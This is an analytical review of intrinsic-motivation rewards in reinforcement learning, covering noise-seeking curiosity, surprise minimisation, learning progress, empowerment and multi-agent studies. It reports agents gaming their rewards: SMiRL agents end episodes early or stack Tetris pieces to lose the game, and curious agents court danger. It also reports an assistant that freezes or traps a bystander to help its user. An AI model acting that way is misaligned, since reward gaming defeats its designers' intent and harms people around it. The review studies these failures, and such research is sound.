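Random network distillation rewards an agent when one network makes errors in copying the output of a second, frozen network. An agent rewarded this way should not be drawn to the television at all. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) argue that the method removes the error due to chance, because the frozen network always gives the same output for the same image.

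This works for a television with few channels. For example, the agent soon learns both faces of a coin, so a coin flip stops earning reward even though its outcome remains random. But a screen of white noise almost never repeats an image, so the learning network keeps making errors unless it has learned to copy the frozen network well on noise in general. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that random network distillation was vulnerable to noise with many different images.

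In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested agents that searched a 3D maze for a red box worth 1 point. An agent could turn left, turn right, move forward or watch television, and watching replaced its view with fresh white noise wherever it was. An agent with no curiosity bonus achieved an average return of 0.85. Agents given a bonus based on random network distillation, or on disagreement between several predictors, did worse.

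Le and colleagues propose a memory for surprises as a remedy. Another network learns to reproduce the original predictor's errors, and the agent's reward depends on how badly this network reproduces the latest error. A large error therefore earns little reward if it resembles earlier ones. With this memory, random network distillation improved by about 25 per cent, to a return of 0.9, and the agent watched less television. In the moments that the researchers compared, though, noise still earned more intrinsic reward than walls or the red box.

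In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a four-room maze with noise that the agent could not influence. In one room, an extra coordinate of the agent's observation took a new random value at every step. The researchers compared an agent with a random-network novelty bonus to a goal-conditioned agent, which has no novelty bonus and heads for places that its network represents as similar to the goal.

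The agent with the novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, even after it had found the goal. It visited 91 per cent of the possible combinations of position and noise value, compared with 36 per cent for the goal-conditioned agent. In the same maze without noise, it covered slightly less than the goal-conditioned agent, 82 per cent against 90. Noise reduced the novelty agent's success rate by about 11 per cent, only a little more than the 8 per cent drop for the goal-conditioned agent, so an agent can waste a lot of time on noise and still do its task fairly well.

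The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the novelty bonus. The novelty agent with its bonus switched off would have been a better control. Neither agent could affect the noise, so the result is evidence about whether noise distracts agents, not about whether they would change their environment.

### Novelty and danger

Novelty bonuses can also draw agents towards danger. Burda and colleagues found that once an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge could reliably collect all the extrinsic rewards it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that these dangerous interactions stay novel because they are hard to achieve and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

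The bonus over a single episode fits this explanation, since many of its peaks came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, passed a difficult obstacle or lost a life. An agent that has run out of new rooms can still get fairly rare images from a near miss, and it can create another near miss at any time.

Burda and colleagues reduced the penalty for risk-taking by letting the agent's expected novelty reward continue past the end of a game. They reasoned that a curious player who fails a tricky jump loses only the time it takes to replay familiar rooms. Agents explored more rooms with this setting. But the same choice can also make agents careful. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, agents trained on prediction error tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to a beginning they already knew well. Curious agents seem to take risks when the danger is more novel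 than what follows it.

Le and colleagues measured how curiosity bonuses affected returns in a small grid world where the agent has to cross a field of lava to reach a goal. With no bonus, the average return was 0.78. A bonus based on prediction error on inverse-dynamics features reduced it to 0.56, and random network distillation reduced it to 0.25, because agents were drawn to places near the lava that were hard to predict and often fatal. Results varied a great deal between the five runs. Adding the surprise memory raised the two returns to 0.85 and 0.71 respectively, so only the first was higher than the return with no bonus.

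### Subtracting the noise

One repair is to estimate how much of an error is due to chance and stop paying for that part. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the predictor two outputs, a forecast ŝ′ of the next image and an estimate σ̂² of how far the real image will vary around it. The reward is

r = average over pixels of [(s′ − ŝ′)² − η·σ̂²]

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract.

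Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best forecast is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. Once the network has learned that the variance is also 0.25, the reward with η = 1 is zero. If a pixel is predictable but unfamiliar, the network may make the same error of 0.25 while estimating almost no variance, and the agent then receives a reward of nearly 0.25.

In one test, an agent explored a grid of four or six rooms and had an action whose only effect was to scramble about half of its next observation. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar pattern in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when they added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Random network distillation and inverse-dynamics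 features did better than noise subtraction in the ordinary games but were vulnerable when the agent could switch on the photographs.

For these two games, the researchers set η to 2. If the network estimates the variance correctly, the reward from the random pixel is then 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Switching on the noise therefore lowers the agent's reward instead of just leaving it unchanged, which may account for part of the result.

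The method relies on the network to distinguish random noise from patterns it hasn't learned yet, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that it may not do so cleanly. Its noise estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar images, which are the ones a curious agent is supposed to find. If the network classifies a new, learnable pattern as noise, the agent gets little reward for studying it.

Other fixes keep forecasting errors out of the reward. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) rewards the agent for how badly a network reconstructs the next observation after seeing it, so the network does not have to predict it. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) describes a system that still trains a predictor but keeps its errors separate from the reward.

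### Rewarding progress

A learning-progress reward should need no estimate of the noise, but it has been hard to compute for deep networks. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer a method called learning progress monitoring, which works as follows:

1. A predictor forecasts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. After every N steps, the predictor trains on the observations collected so far.
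3. A second network, the error model, trains on the recorded errors. It learns what error the previous version of the predictor would typically make in each situation.
4. The reward is the error model's estimate for the old predictor minus the actual error of the new one, both as logarithms.

If the old predictor's typical error in a situation was 0.08 and the new one's is 0.04, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. On pure static, both predict equally badly, so the reward averages zero.

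Hou and colleagues use an error model rather than directly comparing the predictor with a saved copy of its earlier version, because that comparison can be negative even when the predictor has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero when there is no information to gain. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but this lower bound does not guarantee that a more informative observation always earns a larger reward.

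The first test used handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With progress monitoring, the rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With the noise-subtracting method, this took about 400 steps, and the two rewards differed during that time, so an agent would have favoured the random digits for a while.

The second test was a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no extrinsic reward. The progress-monitoring agent visited 1,434 places when one room had a wall of random pixels, and 1,340 when its view changed to a random photograph whenever it stood idle. Both were the best results of any method compared. Without noise, it came just behind a method that rewards distance from remembered views, which reached 1,276. Averaged over the three conditions, it led the next best method by 7.6 per cent. It visited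 more places with the noisy wall than without it, probably because of variation between runs.

The Mountain Car task shows the trade-offs more clearly. The researchers added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent reached, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise available | Relative drop |
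|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Ordinary prediction error was among the best rewards without noise and the worst with it. Noise hurt progress monitoring the least, but without noise it explored less than several rivals. Its lead over disagreement with noise is smaller than the variation between its own runs. The poor result for noise subtraction also differs from what its inventors found, so the results may depend a good deal on how well each team set up its rivals' methods.

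In six Atari games, Hou and colleagues added two idle actions that replaced the next observation with a random photograph. Progress monitoring had the best results in four of the games. In Space Invaders, its score fell by 3.9 per cent, while the score of the method that had been best without noise fell to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, progress monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for random network distillation. The intrinsic reward of the agent using progress monitoring faded as it got to know its surroundings, then jumped when it reached a new area. The reward thus came back when the agent had new things to learn, which it had found rather than made.

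In a lava-crossing task, agents with progress monitoring succeeded about as often as agents rewarded for prediction error on inverse-dynamics features. Both did better than agents using the other methods tested, but progress monitoring did not solve the problem of danger.

### Renewable lessons

All of these tests use noise that the agent cannot learn to predict. They test prediction-error rewards fairly, and they show that agents can learn to find and exploit a noise source even when they have to switch it on. They cannot show whether a learning-progress agent would shape its environment, because such an agent has an incentive to find or make something like the button machine rather than to seek noise. None of the studies reviewed here gave a learning-progress agent a renewable supply of things that are easy to learn.

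Progress monitoring might be quite vulnerable to a supply of new patterns. It measures improvement in the logarithm of the error, so reducing the error from 0.0008 to 0.0004 gives as much reward as reducing it from 0.08 to 0.04. The logarithm has no lower limit, so in principle even a single noiseless source could keep producing reward as the error shrinks. In the digit test, though, the reward for the repeated image fell to zero, presumably because the network stopped improving. New patterns would let the network improve again, which would bring back the reward.

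A small change to the existing mazes would be enough to test this. Instead of a random photograph, the action could show a new simple picture and repeat it until the predictor had trained on it. A second action could always show the same old picture, and a third could show static. A learning-progress agent that acted on its incentive would come to use the first action far more than the other two, and would keep using it after exploring the maze. Training another agent with the same algorithm but no intrinsic reward would show how often an agent uses the first action by chance.

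## Experiments on agents that make their surroundings predictable or controllable

Researchers have tested agents rewarded for predictability or control in worlds with doors, switches and movable blocks. A single change, such as shutting the door on a noisy room, can raise such an agent's reward at every later step. A prediction-error agent with a remote control, by contrast, has to keep changing the channel to keep earning reward, because each picture is surprising only when it first appears.

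Most of these researchers wanted their agents to reshape their world. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) compare surprise minimisation to people building cities to shield themselves from cold, wind and storms, and Salge and colleagues begin with beavers' dams and bees' hives. In several of the test worlds, the agent was within a few steps of a useful change. The results are good evidence that these rewards can lead agents to reshape their environment, but not good evidence of how often this would happen in a world that nobody had set up for it.

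### Rewarding familiar states

SMiRL, short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for being in states like those it has already seen in the current episode. It uses a density model, which estimates how likely each possible state is. The reward is

r = log p(s)

where p is the model fitted to the states before s. After each step, the agent adds the new state to its record and refits the model. Unlike the surprise-minimisation formula given earlier, this reward takes no account of the agent's last action or the order of events. A traffic light that changed on a perfectly regular schedule would still cost the agent reward, because the model would give red and green only half the probability each.

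Berseth and colleagues used a small Tetris board of 40 squares. For each square, the model records the share of earlier steps in which a block occupied it. If that share is 10 per cent, the square adds log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15 bits, to the reward when it is empty, and log₂ 0.1, or about −3.3 bits, when it is occupied. The agent therefore loses much less reward on a board that stays nearly empty than on one that keeps filling up in new ways.

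The agent learned to clear rows almost perfectly and stopped losing games. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing, although it got no reward for score or survival. Agents rewarded for prediction error or by random network distillation built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse during training. In two Doom scenarios with enemies that throw fireballs, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse.

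Berseth and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited, where a higher number means more varied states. The numbers are comparable only within a row, and they can be negative in Doom because the model there uses continuous probability densities.

| Game | Random actions | Random network distillation | Surprise minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
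| Doom, dodging fireballs | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Carnival | 130.8 | 151.2 | 107.7 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Carnival, an Atari shooting gallery, the surprise-minimising agent reduced the number of moving objects on the screen. In River Raid, it did worse at its own objective than an agent that pressed buttons at random. So rewarding an agent for minimising surprise doesn't guarantee that it will learn to make a game more predictable.

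Agents also learned to get reward in ways that Berseth and colleagues did not want. In Doom, they ended the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting scene. In Tetris, they quickly stacked pieces into a single tower, which ended the game. Because the reward in Tetris is never above zero, a shorter game also gives the agent less time to lose reward. The researchers made the Doom agent invulnerable and had the Tetris board reset without ending the episode. The near-perfect play in Tetris therefore depended on the researchers removing an easier strategy.

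A third test used a maze with enemies that chase the agent and a safe room that they cannot enter. The doors on the way to the safe room move between episodes, so the agent must face unfamiliar views while it looks for them. An agent with only the surprise-minimising reward did not explore enough to reach the room. An agent that also received a bonus for visiting new places learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. The agent did not change the maze, but many useful changes to an environment require the same kind of trade-off.

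Designers can also choose what such an agent builds. Berseth and colleagues put pictures of a Tetris pattern, either a box shape or a checkerboard, into the agent's record before the episode began, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble that pattern.

### Two policies in one body

An agent that minimises surprise has no reason to act if it starts somewhere predictable. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, address this by having two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy receives the SMiRL reward, computed from the agent's observations. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's reward on the next turn, so it benefits from leaving the agent in surprising situations that are hard for Control to escape. Only the second half of Control's turn counts towards the reward, which gives Control time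 for actions that increase surprise at first but reduce it later.

In one experiment, a door connects a dark, empty room to a room full of randomly changing colours. The agent starts in the noisy room with the door open. Control acts for 32 steps, Explore for 32, and Control for another 32. Fickinger and colleagues saw three phases during training:

1. Both policies moved around more or less at random.
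2. Control learned to find the door and go into the dark room. Explore responded by taking the agent back to the noisy room, as far from the door as it could get, so that Control could not return in time.
3. Control learned to lock the agent in the dark room during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get back to the noise.

Locking the door is a clear case of environment shaping. It brings Control little immediate benefit, since the agent is already in the dark, but it protects Control's reward on the next turn. A surprise-minimising policy on its own can learn to enter the dark room, but it would have little reason to lock the door, because nothing would take the agent out again.

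Another world has a switch that stops the colours from changing. Neither the agent rewarded by random network distillation nor the agents trained by asymmetric self-play learned to press it. Asymmetric self-play rewards one policy for reaching situations that another policy fails to reproduce. Random colour changes make those situations harder to reproduce, so stopping them would lower the first policy's reward. The SMiRL agent and the two-policy agent both learned to press the switch, about equally often. When the researchers cleared the two-policy agent's record after every pair of turns, it pressed the switch more often than the SMiRL agent. They think this is because the agent could no longer gain from going back to places it had seen, so it had more to gain from stopping the colour changes immediately.

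The novelty-seeking agent probably has an incentive to leave the switch alone, because stopping the colours would remove a supply of unfamiliar images. Fickinger and colleagues instead attribute its behaviour to having no incentive to control its environment. All the agents used the same basic learning algorithm in the same world, so comparing them can link a change in the environment to the reward. However, Fickinger and colleagues trained each agent six times and compared only the best three runs, so their results are better evidence of what each reward can produce than of what it usually produces.

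They also tested the agents in a world of four rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights. During training, the two-policy agent visited all four rooms. The novelty-seeking agent spent much of its time on the lights, and the SMiRL agent stayed in dark rooms or turned to face a wall. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that each kind of intrinsic reward has typical failures and that some can make up for the weaknesses of others.

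An agent can reduce surprise by facing a wall, without changing anything in the rest of its surroundings. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) reward low entropy in the agent's estimate of the state of the world rather than in its camera images. This estimate includes things the agent cannot currently see, so looking away from a moving object should leave the agent uncertain about it. In several environments it could see only partly, the agent learned to find moving objects and bring them under control.

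### Pushing blocks and stopping obstacles

Simulated evolution can also find these strategies. In *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) evolved groups of simulated robots that can push blocks around a grid. Each robot has six sensors that detect other robots and six that detect blocks in the cells in front of it. One neural network chooses the robot's actions and another predicts its next sensor readings. The score is the average accuracy of these predictions, where 1 is perfect, and includes no reward for building anything. An evolutionary algorithm selected and mutated pairs of networks for 100 generations, and Kaiser and Hamann repeated this process 20 times for each set-up.

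With 32 robots and 32 blocks on the smaller grid, the robots moved blocks in 14 of the 20 runs. Blocks were mostly scattered at the start of 92.5 per cent of the runs, but at the end of only 37.5 per cent. Many blocks ended up in pairs, and a few in lines or clusters. The robots then left the blocks there, so the change lasted. With 50 robots and 50 blocks on a larger grid, the robots moved blocks in only 7 runs, and with 25 robots and 75 blocks, in only 6. In runs where the blocks stayed put, the robots mostly turned on the spot, which also made their sensor readings easy to predict.

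Kaiser and Hamann then fixed the forecasts in advance, so the robots could raise their score only by making their surroundings match the forecasts. When the forecast was a block in every nearby cell, the robots moved blocks in every run. With 50 robots and 50 blocks, they formed clusters in 80 per cent of the runs, although their typical score was only 0.64.

When the forecast was fixed at no blocks or robots ahead, the robots moved blocks in almost every run. Grouping blocks together leaves more empty space to look at. With 50 robots and 50 blocks, the typical score was 0.907, compared with 0.866 when evolution was free to choose the forecasts. Evolution could presumably also have produced a network that always predicted empty cells, which would have let the robots score just as well. If so, the first experiment gave the robots an incentive to group the blocks more than they did, but evolution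 failed to find that better strategy.

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add a preference for predictability to an ordinary task. Their agents maximise

expected task reward − k·h

where h is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about the next state given the states so far, and k sets how much predictability matters. The agent learns a model of its world and uses the model's errors to estimate h. A traffic light on a regular schedule would cost this agent nothing once it had learned the schedule.

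In one task, a robot has to cross a grid with moving obstacles. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for a collision. It can also stop the obstacles with a switch, but then the goal is worth only 0.95. Agents trained on the task reward alone tended to leave the obstacles moving and steer around them. Agents with the entropy penalty consistently switched the obstacles off before crossing.

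Using the switch reduces the agent's task reward only slightly. A collision scores 2 points less than reaching the goal, so the switch is worth using for the task reward alone if it prevents a collision in more than 2.5 per cent of attempts. In a more dangerous grid, an ordinary agent might learn to use it too. The experiment shows that a preference for predictability can make an agent give up a small amount of task reward for a change it would not otherwise make.

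The same penalty led to different behaviour in tasks without a switch. On a grid with a slippery area, where the robot had a 35 per cent chance of spinning in a random direction, the agents took a longer route around it. In simulated highway traffic, they slowed from an average speed of 5.6 to about 5.1 and stopped overtaking. In another driving task, the main source of uncertainty was a roundabout, and a strong penalty made the agents drive fast to get through it sooner. An agent penalised for uncertainty can therefore avoid it, hurry away from it or remove its source, depending on which option loses it the least reward.

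### Rebuilding a block world

Empowerment gives an agent a reason to change its world even when nothing in it is random. Salge and colleagues tested this in a world of cubes similar to the game Minecraft. The standard agent has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, take or place a block in six directions, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing.

Here, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different positions it could be in after 15 steps. With 12 actions available at each step, there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, far too many to check, so the program simulates 1,000 random sequences and counts the different positions where the agent ends up. It does this from the state that would follow each possible next action, and the agent takes the action with the highest count. The count includes only the agent's position, so a block is useful or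 harmful only through its effect on where the agent can go.

In the first experiment, Salge and colleagues gave agents with three kinds of body the same small world, three cubes wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the bottom five layers. After 1,000 turns, the results were very different:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels.
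- An agent that could fly dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. It often left the corners standing, because clearing them would have meant leaving its good position in the centre.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually left the world as it was. If it dug a hole, it could not get out again.

The agent that stayed put still counted the places it could reach by digging down, although it would have been stuck there. A version of empowerment that counts only places from which the agent can return would exclude those places.

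Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each kind of agent would have had in another's place. The climber's finished world gave the flyer less empowerment than the climber, and the flyer's world suited the climber badly. This is good evidence that the agents had not simply made the world better for everyone. The comparison also distinguishes a change to the world from a change in the agent's own position, because another climber could use the staircase after the first had gone.

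The next two experiments added lava, which kills the agent on contact. A dead agent can reach only one position, so its empowerment is log 1, or zero. This gives the agent a reason to stay alive without a separate penalty for dying. When a stream of lava divided the world, climbing agents usually fetched a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side within 50 turns. They built this bridge without planning it as a whole, because each step towards it happened to increase the number of places they could reach.

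When lava spread across an open surface, agents barely reacted until it began to block their movements. Then they used one of three strategies. Most often, they put down a block and stood on it, sometimes adding bridges to other blocks. Others dug a shelter, sealed it above them and extended it into a network of tunnels. Some stopped the lava with a dam and a trench, usually when they had already left blocks in useful places. All the agents began in the same situation, and the differences came from random sampling. No agent died in about 50 trials.

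These agents had an exact model of their world, so they did not have to learn what blocks and lava do. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that learned their policies. In Crafter, a survival game in which a player collects resources and makes tools, an agent trained to maximise empowerment learned to gather many different materials. Agents in these experiments also learned to disturb their environment in ways that increased their future control, and they behaved differently from agents trained only to survive. Agents can therefore learn, through training, at least some of the strategies that Salge and colleagues' agents calculated.

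### Lasting changes and learning progress

Suppose flashing lights add 8 bits of randomness to each observation, and an agent can switch them off with 100 steps left in the episode. Switching them off gains a surprise minimiser 800 bits of reward and loses a prediction-error agent the same amount. An agent with a plain novelty reward often does best to leave existing disorder alone, since it gets the reward without acting.

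Fickinger and colleagues give a formula that makes the difference clearer. If every room looks different from the others, the entropy of an agent's observations is the average noise in the rooms it visits plus the entropy of how it divides its time between them. An agent that maximises this total, and can divide its time freely, spends time in each room in proportion to 2^h, where h is the room's noise in bits. With one silent room and one that has 8 bits of noise, it spends over 99 per cent of its time in the noisy one. An agent that minimises the total spends all its time in the silent room, so it gains nothing by switching off the noise in the other. Surprise minimisation is therefore most likely to lead to environment shaping when the agent cannot easily reach a quiet place, or when something keeps forcing it out of one.

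Novelty rewards can still lead an agent to change an environment where little happens on its own. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that chooses between seeking and avoiding surprise. The agent measures its control by how much the entropy of its states differs, in either direction, from that of an agent acting at random. Applying this measure to Berseth and colleagues' figures for Tetris gives 70 per cent for surprise minimisation and 9 per cent for random network distillation. In Gravitar, the figures are 16 and 18 per cent, so the novelty-seeking agent altered the variety of its states slightly more. The agent that kept making banks reappear in Bank Heist also changed its environment, but it had to renew the change repeatedly, whereas a locked door or a staircase remains useful.

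A learning-progress agent has no direct reason to switch the lights off or leave them on, because it can learn nothing from randomness. It might switch them off if they obscured a pattern or slowed its learning. It could also use a staircase or a bridge to reach new things to learn. Some changes that increase empowerment would therefore probably increase learning progress too. But once the agent had learned what was upstairs, the staircase would bring no more reward. A tidy room would likewise bring reward only while the agent was learning its layout.

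Such an agent would therefore have less reason to settle into a stable arrangement than the agents in these experiments. It would earn more reward by rearranging its surroundings, learning what it could from the result and then rearranging them again, or by building something that kept producing new patterns. The two-policy agent also alternates between surprising situations and calm ones, but its Control policy earns reward for returning to familiar states, whether or not it learns anything.

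Training a learning-progress agent to make these changes may also be harder, because its reward for a change can run out before it learns to make the change reliably. SMiRL avoids this problem by starting a new record of states in every episode, so pressing a switch can earn about as much reward in the thousandth episode as in the first.

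## Evidence on other agents and people

Another agent may provide learning for longer than a staircase or a tidy room. It can react to what the learner does, and if it is learning too, its behaviour keeps changing, so the reward need not run out after a few encounters. The learner could earn this reward by watching others, keeping an interaction going, or changing how others behave and what they can do. The evidence for these three routes is quite different.

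### Watching other agents

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) tested whether a learning-progress reward would draw a learner's attention to lifelike behaviour. The learner stands in the middle of a simulated 3D room and can only turn to look around. Identical-looking spheres occupy the four corners, and the learner can see at most one corner at a time. Some spheres stay still, move back and forth or wander at random. The "animate" ones visit objects, chase or copy each other, or play peekaboo.

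The reward compares the current predictor with a running average of its past versions, which mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so updates. When Kim and colleagues instead compared it with the version from one update earlier, the two were often too similar to give a useful signal, and the learner had no clear preference in seven of eight tests.

With the running average, the learner spent much more time watching the animate spheres than with any other reward. In a room with one animate behaviour and three randomly moving spheres, it never fixated on the random spheres. A prediction-error learner fixated on them in all eight tests, and a learner using random network distillation did in four. The inverse of the final prediction error was on average about 14 times as high for the learning-progress agent as for an agent that looked around at random.

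The agent's interest in the animate spheres often peaked early and faded as its predictions became accurate, as expected from fixed sources of learning progress.

The peekaboo sphere hides when the learner looks at it, starts to peek out if the learner keeps looking, and comes back into the open when the learner looks away. The learner could change the sphere's behaviour, but Kim and colleagues measured only where the learner looked, so the experiment is evidence about attention and not about whether the learner tries to change its environment. They also gave the learner the positions of visible objects and told it which spheres interacted, which made the task easier. In a pilot with twelve adults and real rolling robots, people also preferred to watch the animate behaviours.

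### Keeping an interaction going

Burda and colleagues replaced the computer opponent in the video game Pong with a second curious player. Both sides earned reward only for prediction error, so neither had a reason to win points. During training, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, the program that runs the game. It began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the players.

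A missed ball ends the rally and returns the game to a familiar position, which may be why the players learned to keep rallies going. Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation. The players also shared the first layers of one network, which chose a joint action for both bats, so the result is closer to one agent controlling both sides than to two independent agents learning to cooperate.

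In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) trained two agents with separate policies in a simulated version of a psychology experiment. The agents move around a circle and can sense only whether they are touching something, which could be the other agent, a fixed object or the other agent's shadow. The shadow copies that agent's movements from a set distance away, but an agent feels nothing when its partner touches its shadow. A preference for the agent over its shadow therefore suggests a preference for contact that both sides can feel. Human pairs in the original experiment spent most of their time interacting with each other.

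Each agent has a predictor that forecasts whether it will touch something at the next step, with confidence p. Its curiosity reward is

r = 1 − p if the forecast is right, and r = pⁿ if it is wrong

where n is a fixed exponent. A wrong forecast made with near certainty earns almost 1, while a right one made with the same confidence earns almost nothing. Once the predictor is fairly good, the agent does best in situations that look predictable but can still surprise it.

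Fernando and colleagues compared this reward with several that they designed to make agents want to be understood.

| Reward | What earns it | Contact with the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Mainly confident mistakes, once the predictor is good | No overall preference |
| Imitation | Copying a recent pattern of touches, or having one copied | Preferred |
| Influence and impressionability | A growing statistical link between the touches an agent makes and those it receives, in both directions | Preferred |
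| Influence only | The same link, but only from touches made to touches received later | Preferred about as much |
| Influence and impressionability, with a two-step delay | The same link in both directions, although each agent acts two steps late | Strongly preferred |

The curious agents preferred each other for a short time early in training. Even at the end of training, in the sample episodes, they earned reward faster when touching the other agent or its shadow than when touching the fixed object. But a limited predictor also makes mistakes about fixed objects, so the agents could find surprises without each other. The other rewards depend on a response, which a fixed object cannot give.

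Fernando and colleagues then gave one agent a reason to move the other. At the start of each episode, the first agent saw a signal showing which half of the circle the second agent should be in. The first agent gained a point for every step the second agent spent in that half and lost one for every step it spent in the other. The second agent earned nothing for being in either half.

With the influence and impressionability reward, the first agent learned to lead the second to the correct half by interacting with it. Without any intrinsic reward, the second agent did not cooperate. The first agent also guided the second less well when the agents were rewarded for influencing but not for being influenced.

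In this experiment, one agent steered another to earn an extrinsic reward. The second agent's intrinsic reward made it easier to steer, because the first could offer it rewarding interaction in the right place. Someone who controlled a curious agent's supply of things to learn could steer it the same way. But the two agents had trained together, and Fernando and colleagues don't expect their policies to work with partners they hadn't trained with.

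### An assistant that takes control away from a bystander

Researchers have also used empowerment to train assistants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how an assistant rewarded for its user's empowerment, rather than its own, affects a bystander in the same space.

The three agents share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn 1 point for reaching a goal and then get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes can block their way. The assistant moves boxes and does not know either agent's goal when it maximises empowerment.

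Yang and colleagues measure how much an agent's actions tell us about where it will be three steps later. Unlike the definition of empowerment given earlier, theirs does not take a maximum over ways of choosing actions. The assistant's reward is the user's empowerment at each step, added up over the episode with discounting. Write J_B for the same sum calculated for the bystander. The bystander's loss is then

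D = J_B(random assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. An assistant that acts at random is a slightly awkward standard, because it might free a trapped bystander by accident. A trained assistant can therefore count as disempowering someone just by leaving them where they were.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

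| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant did not always leave the bystander worse off. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and so is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

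The power to freeze the bystander had very different effects under the two objectives. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think this is because the bystander's movements act as noise that interferes with the user's progress. This resembles an agent switching off moving obstacles, except that the obstacle is another agent.

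The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because the program that estimates the user's empowerment treats everyone else as moving at random. This may be due to the estimate more than to empowerment itself, since a program that accounted for the freezing might calculate that the user has more control when a bystander can't move.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with a random assistant, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the random one, added up over time with discounting. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The bystander loses overall if

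η·δ_B > ε

For example, if η is 6 and the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits in each trade-off, it loses at least 3 bits in total. If it gains at most 2 bits in other ways, it ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The theorem is little more than the arithmetic fact that the bystander ends up worse off when its losses exceed its gains. It does not predict how often an assistant will choose such trade-offs. They can arise at a narrow passage, when closing it helps the user but leaves the bystander with fewer places to go.

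To see how the losses came about, Yang and colleagues looked at layouts with some of the largest ones:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow gap and stood in it. This varied a lot between training runs.
- An assistant that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had little to gain by moving the box.
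- An assistant with the power to freeze the bystander used it directly, without rearranging anything.

As a remedy, they tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts in which agents had to pick up a key before entering the goal. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goal more often, but the user did so less often. The sum weights the user and the bystander equally, but other weights are possible. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each of them could take.

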